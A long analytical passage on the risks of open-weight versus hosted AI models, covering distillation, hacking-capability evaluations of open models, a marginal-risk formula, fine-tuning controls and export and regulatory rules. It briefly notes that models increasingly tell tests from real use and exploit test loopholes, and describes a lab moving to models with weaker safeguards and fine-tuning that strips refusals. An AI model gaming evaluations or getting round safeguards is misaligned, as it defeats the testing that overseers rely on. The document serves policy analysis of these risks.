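To defend against distillation, Anthropic looks for patterns across many accounts and tries to link those accounts to one organisation, so that it can act against all of them together. It also requires suspicious customers to prove their identity, shares warning signs with other companies, and has Claude give a summary of its reasoning instead of the full record. These measures can't recover answers that a distiller has already collected.

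Restricting access seems to work better than policing it. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which it offers only to vetted organisations. It could have missed an attempt, but a programme with few customers is much easier to watch than a public service.

Strong safeguards also made a difference in at least one case. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to distil Fable 5's hacking skills, but gave up after finding that the model's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then turned to another American company's leading model and to Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, because they judged their safeguards to be weaker.

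### Rivals that get there on their own

A provider could prevent all theft, leaks and distillation and still lose its lead, because other developers read the same published research, buy similar hardware and train on much of the same public text. Developers also produce some abilities without planning to, as Moonshot did with the hacking skills of K3.1 Pro.

When a rival develops the same capability independently, nothing has leaked from the original provider, whose controls can protect only its own copy. Governments can slow independent development by restricting advanced chips, and a rival can choose to withhold the capability, as Moonshot partly did.

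Outsiders usually cannot tell how much of a rival's progress came from distillation and how much from its own work, because most developers use both and publish little about their training data. But they can measure how long the rival took to catch up.

### How far open-weight models trail

Capability lag is the time until an open-weight model matches what a closed model could already do. In symbols,

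L = t(open) − t(closed)

where t(open) is the open model's release date and t(closed) is the release date of the earliest closed model that did about equally well on the same test. The answer depends on the test, so there is no single lag for AI as a whole.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*, estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the frontier overall in November 2025 and said the lag had been getting shorter. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a more precise estimate for cybersecurity. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for technically minded beginners to ones that need ten years' experience. It also tested them on simulated company networks to see how much of a long attack they could complete without help.

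On the short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models that were four months older. On the simulated networks it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the main network test it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking even when it was new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests and cannot always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get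 the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American government testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability.

The first test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches on the way from triggering a flaw to taking control of the program. K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never reached the last and most serious stage, which the leading American models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

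The second test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had finished it in six and seven out of ten. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone first gave it a way in.

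The testers called the assessment preliminary and could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They based their overall rating of K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a way through.

They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap between 32.2% and 76.2% therefore reflects a difference in ability. The practical difference would be smaller for someone choosing between K3 and the public version of an American model, because the public version would block some of the work.

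Open models can score far below the newest closed models while being only months behind them. GLM-5.2 had got about as far as Opus 4.5 in the same network attack, and K3 got further than GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so K3 was less than eight months behind on that test. The newest American models were far ahead largely because closed models had improved quickly in the meantime. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded. It is uncertain whether open models will match those jumps as quickly as they matched earlier ones.

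AISI's estimates predate three open-weight models: Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon's Ergo and Mistral's Large 4. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is worse at hacking than closed models that are at least three months old. This gives a rough idea of that model's lag, but Moonshot is assessing its own product, and its claim sets no upper limit on the lag.

### Why the lag differs between fields

Moonshot says K3.1 Pro was closer to the best closed models in coding than in hacking, partly because the company had removed security material from its training. Another reason may be that programming is unusually easy to practise. A computer can check whether a program works, so a developer can generate millions of exercises and mark them automatically. It can mark some hacking exercises too, but those that involve a long attack on a realistic network are harder to build and slower to run.

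Distillation probably widens the difference. Anthropic says the distillation campaigns it found mostly targeted coding, reasoning and software tool use, which hosted models also demonstrate most freely. Providers filter hacking more heavily, so a distiller gets fewer useful examples of it. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. Zhipu's reported failure with Fable 5 fits that explanation, but nobody has tested it on K3.

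In biology, open tools may not lag behind closed ones at all for some purposes, because many of the strongest specialised tools are already open. Among general chatbots, OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss was about level with o3, a closed model less than four months older, in SecureBio's external tests. A provider estimating how long it has before open models catch up should therefore look at the particular ability it is worried about.

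### What one provider's restraint can achieve

When a provider holds back a dangerous ability, it gains time only until somebody can get the same ability elsewhere. If n other sources will match the model after L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ months, then withholding it gains at most

min(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ)

months. A provider might keep a model behind strict checks for two years, but if a rival offers a similar one with weak safeguards after three months and an open-weight version appears after six, the strict checks gain three months against most people. They gain six against someone who needs to run the model in private.

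Once an ability reaches open models, it may also cost less to use. AISI estimates that one full attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. Those extra attempts would help if success depends partly on luck, though they would add little if the model always got stuck at the same step.

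A lag of a few months can still be valuable. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards. Software companies can use that time well because they can often repair a flaw in days or weeks. Governments move more slowly. The United States took 549 days to replace its rules on screening DNA orders, at least twice as long as open models would take to catch up with a given closed model at a lag of four to seven months.

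## How much safety hosting adds

Keeping a model's weights on a server prevents harm only when it stops someone who could not do the same thing another way. It doesn't prevent harm if the provider fails to notice an attacker, or if it turns the attacker away and they download a similar open-weight model instead.

### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, the misuse they enable beyond what closed models and older technologies such as web search already allow. By this measure, an open model that repeats alarming facts from Wikipedia has a low marginal risk.

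Kapoor and colleagues propose that researchers estimate marginal risk by naming a specific threat and the people behind it, finding out how common it already is and what defences exist, and looking for evidence that open models make it worse. Researchers should then assess how easily the defences could adapt, and state their own assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete.

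They also applied the method to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had fine-tuned open image models to make these images, which made them much easier for non-experts to produce, and there were already victims.

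Estimates of marginal risk need regular updating, and the first of these judgements is now out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find software flaws automatically. In August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that researchers at a firm called Dream had found that an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents.

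The answer also depends on how well the controls on closed models work. If they stop most misuse, an open model that is only as capable as the best closed ones could still add a lot of risk. Developers often conclude that such a model adds little, which would be right if anyone could misuse the closed models freely. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that a hosted model is safe, citing the 2023 fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

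### A simple model

Imagine 100 people who would misuse a certain model if its developer published the weights. The developer hosts it instead. Let u be the share of these people who can use an equally capable open model from someone else. Hosting makes no difference to them. Let c be the share of the rest whom the hosted controls stop, whether by refusing, detecting, banning or deterring them. Hosting then averts this share of the misuse that publishing would have allowed:

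(1 − u) × c

Some invented values illustrate how the two numbers interact:

| | Strong controls (c = 0.8) | Weak controls (c = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Few have a substitute (u = 0.1) | 72% | 27% |
| Most have a substitute (u = 0.9) | 8% | 3% |

Improving the controls from weak to strong prevents another 45% of the misuse when substitutes are scarce. When substitutes are common, it prevents only another 5%, so a provider with excellent safeguards could still prevent very little misuse.

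The value of u also changes over time, often suddenly, when somebody publishes a new model. Suppose c is 0.8 and people would have misused a model at a steady rate for two years. Suppose also that there is no substitute for the first eight months, so u is 0, and that u then jumps to 0.9. Hosting averts 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 months' worth of misuse in the first eight months, but only 16 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 1.3 months' worth, in the remaining 16. Together, that is about 32% of the two-year total.

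### Estimating u and c

Nobody has measured either number directly, but there is some evidence about both.

The value of u depends heavily on who the misusers are. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is the joint work of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.ai (Zhipu), which publishes the open-weight GLM models. It distinguishes ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers who can fine-tune a model on one machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to an AI developer's. Running the largest open models takes expensive hardware and expertise, so u should be lower for ordinary users than for a government.

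That difference may not last, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and republish the result for everyone. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for policymakers, says such versions are already freely available. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe expects criminals to start selling access to powerful open models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. Their customers would need no hardware or expertise.

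How much safety hosting adds also depends on what the misuser wants to do. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing body, found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 had hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. An attacker who needed no more than that had a substitute by June. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on a test of exploiting flaws, according to Axios. By these figures, which include Z.ai's own tests, u was higher in August for someone looking for flaws than for someone trying to exploit them.

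Wallace and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's gpt-oss added minimal biological risk over existing open-weight models. In the formula, this means they thought u was already close to 1 for a model of that ability. Their conclusion would not justify publishing a much more capable model, for which u might be close to 0.

The evidence about c is weaker. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that models' safeguards did little to impede novices working on biology tasks with both good and harmful uses. This suggests that c is low, although study volunteers, unlike real criminals, have no reason to fear a ban or a police investigation.

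Providers' own reports can show that c is above zero, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot show, but they don't establish its value. Anthropic describes malicious operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 across seven areas of harm, from cyberattacks to biological misuse, and says it passed intelligence to the authorities where appropriate. But nobody knows how many operations it missed. A provider that stops 100 operations might publish the same report whether it missed 25, which would make c 0.8, or 233, which would make c 0.3.

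*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise says it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. Any confident figure for the safety that hosting adds relies on guesses about u and c.

### Hosting with and without fine-tuning

Offering fine-tuning lowers c because it gives a misuser a second way to get harmful answers. Suppose a provider's controls stop 80% of the people who try to misuse the original model, and its fine-tuning checks stop 60% of those who try that route, which is roughly the rate the best automated auditors have achieved. If success on one route is independent of success on the other, the provider stops 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the people who try both.

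Now suppose the provider offers fine-tuning only to verified customers, and just one misuser in ten can pass verification. Only 4% of misusers would then succeed through fine-tuning (10% × 40%), so c would be 0.8 × 0.96, or about 0.77. With u at 0.5, the options compare as follows:

| Option | c | Misuse averted | What honest users can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, no fine-tuning | 0.80 | 40% | Use the model as the provider built it |
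| Hosted, fine-tuning for any customer | 0.48 | 24% | Also adapt it to their own data, on the provider's terms |
| Hosted, fine-tuning for verified customers | 0.77 | 38% | The same, if they pass verification |
| Published weights | 0 | 0% | Run, study and change it privately, for as long as they like |

On these numbers, opening fine-tuning to everyone removes 40% of the protection that hosting would otherwise provide. Verification restores nearly all of it if it keeps out 90% of misusers, but no provider has published figures that would confirm such a rate. The two routes are also unlikely to be independent, because a provider that bans people after a failed attempt on one makes the other harder to use. Such bans could raise c for open fine-tuning to as much as 0.6.

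A developer can also restrict access at first and release the weights later. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations. In the model's terms, Z.ai kept c above zero until it published the weights, when c fell to zero. Whether it waited long enough is disputed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models with such strong hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Anthropic argued in September that GLM-5.3 posed a major cyberattack risk, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Both companies sell closed models that compete with GLM-5.3.

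### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every misuser equally, but a few could do far more harm than the rest. Suppose 1,000 petty fraudsters would each do one unit of harm, one skilled attacker would do 10,000, and none of them has a substitute. If the provider stops 80% of the fraudsters but has only a 10% chance of stopping the attacker, it stops nearly 80% of misusers but averts only 16% of the expected harm. If it stops 30% of the fraudsters but has a 90% chance of stopping the attacker, it averts about 85%. Providers should therefore put their strictest controls on the worst harms, even if they stop fewer misusers overall.

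An average can also hide failures that happen together. A c of 0.8 could mean that one misuser in five gets through at any time, or that the controls stop everyone for four months, then somebody publishes a way round them and everyone gets through in the fifth month. The second pattern is much more dangerous if several attackers are waiting for an opportunity.

When many products use the same open model, they also share its flaws, and Tse and colleagues point out that a fix helps only if the makers of those products adopt it. But Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to lead to more varied products because people customise these models more, and that variety would make simultaneous failures less severe.

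The formula also leaves out what defenders gain from open weights. A hospital's security team could use a downloaded model to search its own software for flaws without showing the code to another company. Saxe complains that attackers got a powerful open model just as government restrictions kept most defenders from using Anthropic's Mythos. If publishing a model would lead to 100 units of harm and hosting it would avert 40, but defenders with the weights could prevent 50, publishing would be safer. A provider can reduce this disadvantage of hosting by giving defenders early access to the hosted model, as Anthropic did for a small group, but it then has to choose which defenders to help.

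Marginal risk is a poor guide when many developers face the same choice. Suppose ten companies have each published an equally capable model. Any of them could correctly say that withdrawing its own model would achieve nothing because nine others remain. Yet if all ten had hosted their models from the start, u would have been 0 and, with c at 0.8, hosting would have averted 80% of the misuse. The formula suits a company deciding what to do about its own model, but a government setting rules for all ten should consider what happens if they all do the same thing.

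### The case for publishing weights

Even when hosting works as intended, it also limits what honest users can do, and independent safety research may suffer most. Kapoor and colleagues explain that many kinds of research on how models work and fail require access to the weights. Hosts regularly retire models, which makes earlier results impossible to repeat, and their filters can block legitimate studies, such as simulations of online abuse.

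Much of what the public knows about removable safeguards comes from open models. Zloczower and colleagues could run 84 fine-tuning attacks on four of them without asking any company's permission. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls such models "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI". A host could give selected researchers similar access, but it would then be choosing who could scrutinize its models.

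Privacy is another strong argument for open weights. A poison-control firm that fine-tunes a hosted model has to send the provider records of overdoses and suicide attempts, and later its callers' questions. With downloaded weights, none of this needs to leave the firm's own computers. Some organisations, such as a hospital bound by strict confidentiality rules, may be unable to use a hosted service.

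Hosted fine-tuning allows some local adaptation, but the provider chooses the models, the training methods and the limits. Kapoor and colleagues object that this lets a few companies decide what counts as acceptable behaviour for everyone. A clinic might want frank answers about drug use that a provider's policy forbids, and speakers of a small language might want a model that the provider sees no profit in making. If the weights are available, they can adapt the model themselves or have someone do it for them.

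Open models also put pressure on prices. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, as saying that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026), an open letter whose signatories include Microsoft, Meta and IBM, argues that competition among many developers spreads the benefits of AI and keeps customers from being locked into one provider. It also argues that a few closed models would be "single points of failure". Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, so it stands to gain from their success. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights will do much to reduce concentration in the chip industry.

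Dependence on a foreign provider worries governments as well as businesses. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research that found public cloud computing centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the specialised chips that AI needs. Most countries cannot train a leading model, so they have to use a foreign company's service or run an open model. The US order of June 2026, which barred foreigners from Fable 5, gave them a clear reason to prefer an open model.

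Open weights do not bring complete independence, however. Most of the leading open models have come from China, and CFG, a European think tank, warns that adopting them uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". This dependency is weaker, since a Chinese developer can't switch off a downloaded copy, but the developer could stop publishing new models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July speech, and argues that China has not decided how to balance them. If China did restrict releases, u would fall for future models, and hosting elsewhere would become more effective.

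### Does restriction push people out of sight?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, goes further and argues that restricting open weights may make the world less safe by moving activity that could have been monitored to places where nobody monitors it. He predicts that people who lose access to good models will still want them and, without a supervised alternative, will turn to unofficial tools, depend more on foreign cloud services, and move to providers outside Western regulation.

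He supports this with evidence from several fields:

| Evidence | Why it does not settle the question |
|---|---|
| A network smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025 | It shows that people evade controls on hardware, not how much the controls reduced supply overall |
| In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees used prohibited public AI tools | The employers had banned the tools, and many public tools are hosted services that their providers can monitor |
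| Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and free software lets people run many of them at home | The growth happened while open weights were freely available, so restriction need not have caused it |
| DeepSeek built its R1 model despite American limits on chip exports | It shows that a capable company can work around a restriction, not that users moved to unmonitored models because of one |

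None of this evidence compares how people used AI before and after a restriction on model weights. Price is also a simpler explanation for the recent popularity of open models. Augusto Marietti, head of the software company Kong, told Axios that use had surged because leading closed models were "too expensive". For a better test, researchers could measure whether customers switched to open models when Fable 5 went offline in June, and whether they did so as OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service.

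The argument also has a logical gap about deliberate misuse. If a criminal responds to a hosted model's controls by moving to an unmonitored one, the criminal is no better off than if the developer had published an equally capable model. Displacement can therefore reduce the benefit of hosting to zero, but it can't make hosting worse than publishing without some further effect. For example, frustrated honest customers might give open models more money and attention, which would make those models better for criminals too, but Gomes does not measure this effect.

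Gomes is more cautious than his title suggests. He accepts that limiting access can reduce real risks, especially for extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement may offset the gain if there are no good alternatives. He proposes publishing weights widely but building checks into the chips that run them. Many existing chips lack such checks and will stay in use for years, so his argument does not show that publishing a dangerous model today would be safe.

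Gomes expects that supervised cloud services with subsidised access would keep more users where somebody can monitor them, which lends some support to hosted fine-tuning. Offering fine-tuning to verified customers gives many honest businesses a reason to stay with a provider they might leave if it refused all customisation.

### The case for hosting

Bengio and colleagues make the most widely supported case for caution about publishing weights in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report drew on more than 100 experts and a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they say developers should evaluate the risks of open-weight models before releasing them, including what people could do after removing the safeguards.

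Their main reason is that publishing a model is irreversible, while knowledge of its abilities is incomplete. Testing before release has become harder because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after launch, when only a host could still restrict the model. This argument applies even when c is low, because a provider that is poor at stopping individual misusers can still respond once the ability is discovered.

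Bengio and colleagues also warn that attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. This lets them avoid detection by the closed models' owners, who can watch for such attempts on their own servers. If so, publishing one model could lower c for others, which the formula doesn't include. It is also unclear who should be held responsible for the harm when somebody modifies an open model and misuses it.

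They say the benefits of publishing may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. The hard cases then have to be decided on evidence about particular models. *Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 proposal, would likewise tie openness to demonstrated safety instead of ideology or commercial pressure.

### Disagreements about facts and values

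The two sides disagree less than they appear to in public. The letter Nvidia organised says open weights "carry real and distinct risks" and are hard to trace once released. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that his company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*.

A small addition to the formula helps to separate what they still disagree about. Let M be the harm that misuse of a model would do if its developer published the weights. Let B be the value of everything honest users lose if the developer hosts it instead, including the harm that defenders could have prevented with the weights. Hosting is the better choice when

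(1 − u) × c × M > B

The values of u and c, and the lag that determines how long u stays low, are matters of fact, so better evidence could narrow these disagreements. Testing bodies can compare open and closed models on particular harms, outside teams can try to defeat a provider's controls, and police can record which models criminals use. Displacement and the benefits to defenders are also questions of fact, but they are harder to answer.

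M and B are partly factual too, but they also depend on value judgments that no test of a model can settle. Someone has to decide how heavily a small chance of catastrophe should count against cheaper software, better research and privacy for millions of people, and how much it matters that a handful of companies, mostly in one foreign country, set the terms on which everyone else uses AI.

Suppose two people agree that u is 0.9 and c is 0.8, so hosting would avert 8% of the harm. One thinks the benefits lost by hosting are worth 20% of M and would publish. The other gives catastrophic harm four times as much weight, so the same benefits are worth only 5% of M, and would host. More evidence about u would not lead them to the same decision unless it changed their estimate a lot. If u turned out to be 0.5, for example, hosting would avert 40% of the harm and both would host.

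## Export controls and rules on model release

Most rules that could apply to model release depend on something a government can count or locate, such as a company, a border, a stock of chips or an amount of computing. But removing a model's refusals takes very little computing, and someone with downloaded weights can do it anywhere. Governments had a similar problem in the 1990s when they tried to control encryption software, which was also easy to copy.

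### Encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, partly because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Companies needed a licence to export it, and for mass-market products they could usually get one only if they weakened the software to use 40-bit keys. There are about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) such keys, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations. The American version used 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

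The controls affected companies like Netscape, which had products to sell and could be prosecuted, but they had much less effect on published code. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. The government investigated him for nearly three years and dropped the case without charges in 1996, when people all over the world already had the program.

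The rules also treated paper and disks differently. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a textbook containing printed encryption code, but not a disk containing the same code. PGP's supporters took advantage of this by publishing its code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program legally.

Most of the controls ended because American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors that offered strong encryption, and because courts began to treat source code as speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that requiring him to get a licence before publishing was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it happens. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case,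 but in January 2000 the government changed its rules. Since then Americans have been able to post encryption source code online after little more than notifying the government.

Model weights differ from encryption source code in ways that may matter in court. People write source code that others can read, whereas a training program produces weights, which nobody can read in the ordinary sense. Printing the weights in a book would also be impractical, since a trillion weights at 5,000 numbers a page would fill 200 million pages. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still think that restricting either open release or access to a hosted model would be a prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers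 the status of weights unclear but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. In Bernstein's case, the panel had objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadlines, and that applicants had no adequate route to a court. A licensing system for weights could avoid all three faults.

Strong encryption mostly protects the people who use it, and the government's main loss was the ability to gather some intelligence. A model that could help someone cause mass deaths would justify a stricter rule than encryption would.

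### Where export controls can still work

American export law normally exempts technology published without restrictions. The first rule controlling model weights, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, kept this exemption. It required licences to export the unpublished weights of certain models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An article in Just Security notes that the rule explicitly targeted only closed models.

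No one ever had to comply with the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed the category for model weights on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the change, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Even an enforced rule could do little after publication. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once the weights are public. He argues that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints", meaning places that something has to pass through. For AI, the obvious candidates are the developer before it publishes, the hosted service, and the chips needed to train and run models.

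A government could require developers to get a licence before publishing a model. That would be the most direct way to stop a dangerous release, but it would need an exception to the rule on published technology and would raise the free-speech problem in its clearest form. It would also bind only developers within the government's reach, so an American rule could stop Meta from publishing a model but not Moonshot.

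A hosted service is much easier to control than open weights, as the US government showed in June 2026 when it barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An article in Lawfare describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department, describes the order as "unprecedented". Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as free of such border restrictions. Whether using a hosted model counts as an "export" is open to dispute, since the customer receives only the model's answers.

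A model's answers might also count as exports. Another article in Just Security argues that leading models can probably produce technical information that existing rules on defence and dual-use technology already control. Those rules are designed for one known party sending a fixed document to another, whereas a model can write any number of new documents for strangers. A host could at least check its customers and filter the answers.

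Chips are physical objects, so governments can count them and stop them at borders. But Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent time on them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the same November rule that removed the category for weights, tries to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

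Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, but the retraining that restored the filtered knowledge in *Deep Ignorance* ran on two H200s, about 1/380 of the threshold.

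Chip controls can delay the next powerful open model, but they do not make existing ones harder to misuse. A developer could also try to stay under the threshold by renting computing power from several unconnected data centres, and some buyers have already gone to the effort of smuggling chips.

The White House's attitude to open weights has shifted. In August 2025 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the United States should export open-weight models rather than restrict them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). A year later, officials were hinting at restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation. American export law cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China. The US government could forbid American businesses to use or host the model, but that would deprive honest users of a cheap tool while criminals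 kept downloading it.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order directs federal agencies to protect government systems from AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security (Congressional Research Service, 2026, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). It also asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before launch (Cameron, 2026, in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Developers may refuse, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

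Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House had finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. Two days after that report, three anonymous sources told Politico that the framework would cover the best models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but exempt open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as applying to open models made by American companies.

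Exempting open models seems backwards, because a mistake about an open model is harder to correct than one about a hosted model. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for the worst an attacker could do with it, but under the reported framework the government would not ask to examine a successor.

The exemption has some justification, because open models have generally been less capable than the best closed ones and many of their developers are small companies that would struggle with a month's delay. But a capability threshold would be better, since it would exclude weak open models from review without a special exemption. An article in Tech Policy Press attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association. According to the article, the campaign was aimed at the threatened restrictions on Chinese models and "overshot its mark" by getting open models out of safety review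 as well.

The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether a company that took part could also share its models with foreign governments. Whether companies can share them could affect safety directly, because British testers have done some of the best public work on what these models can do.

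Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The government cannot formally block a launch under the order, but ten days after Trump signed it, officials used export controls to take two models offline. Companies would probably consider that when deciding whether to volunteer for review.

### The EU's computing thresholds

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it. Providers must document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it, publish a summary of the training data, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If the model's weights are public and its licence is genuinely open, the provider is exempt from the documentation duty but not from the other two.

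The waiver does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can add models trained with less computation if their impact is comparable. The provider must then reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents, maintain adequate cybersecurity and test the model, including by having people attack it. These duties are the same for hosted and open models, so the Act requires safety work on the most powerful open models, which the American framework reportedly leaves out.

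Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, anyone who modifies a model, including by fine-tuning it, counts as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeats. The table applies this to a model with a trillion weights, assuming 500 tokens per example:

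| Fine-tuning job | Tokens | Operations | Fraction of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 10 passes | 50,000 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 1/11,000,000 |
| The poison-control firm's 2,000 answers, 3 passes | 3 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1/185,000 |
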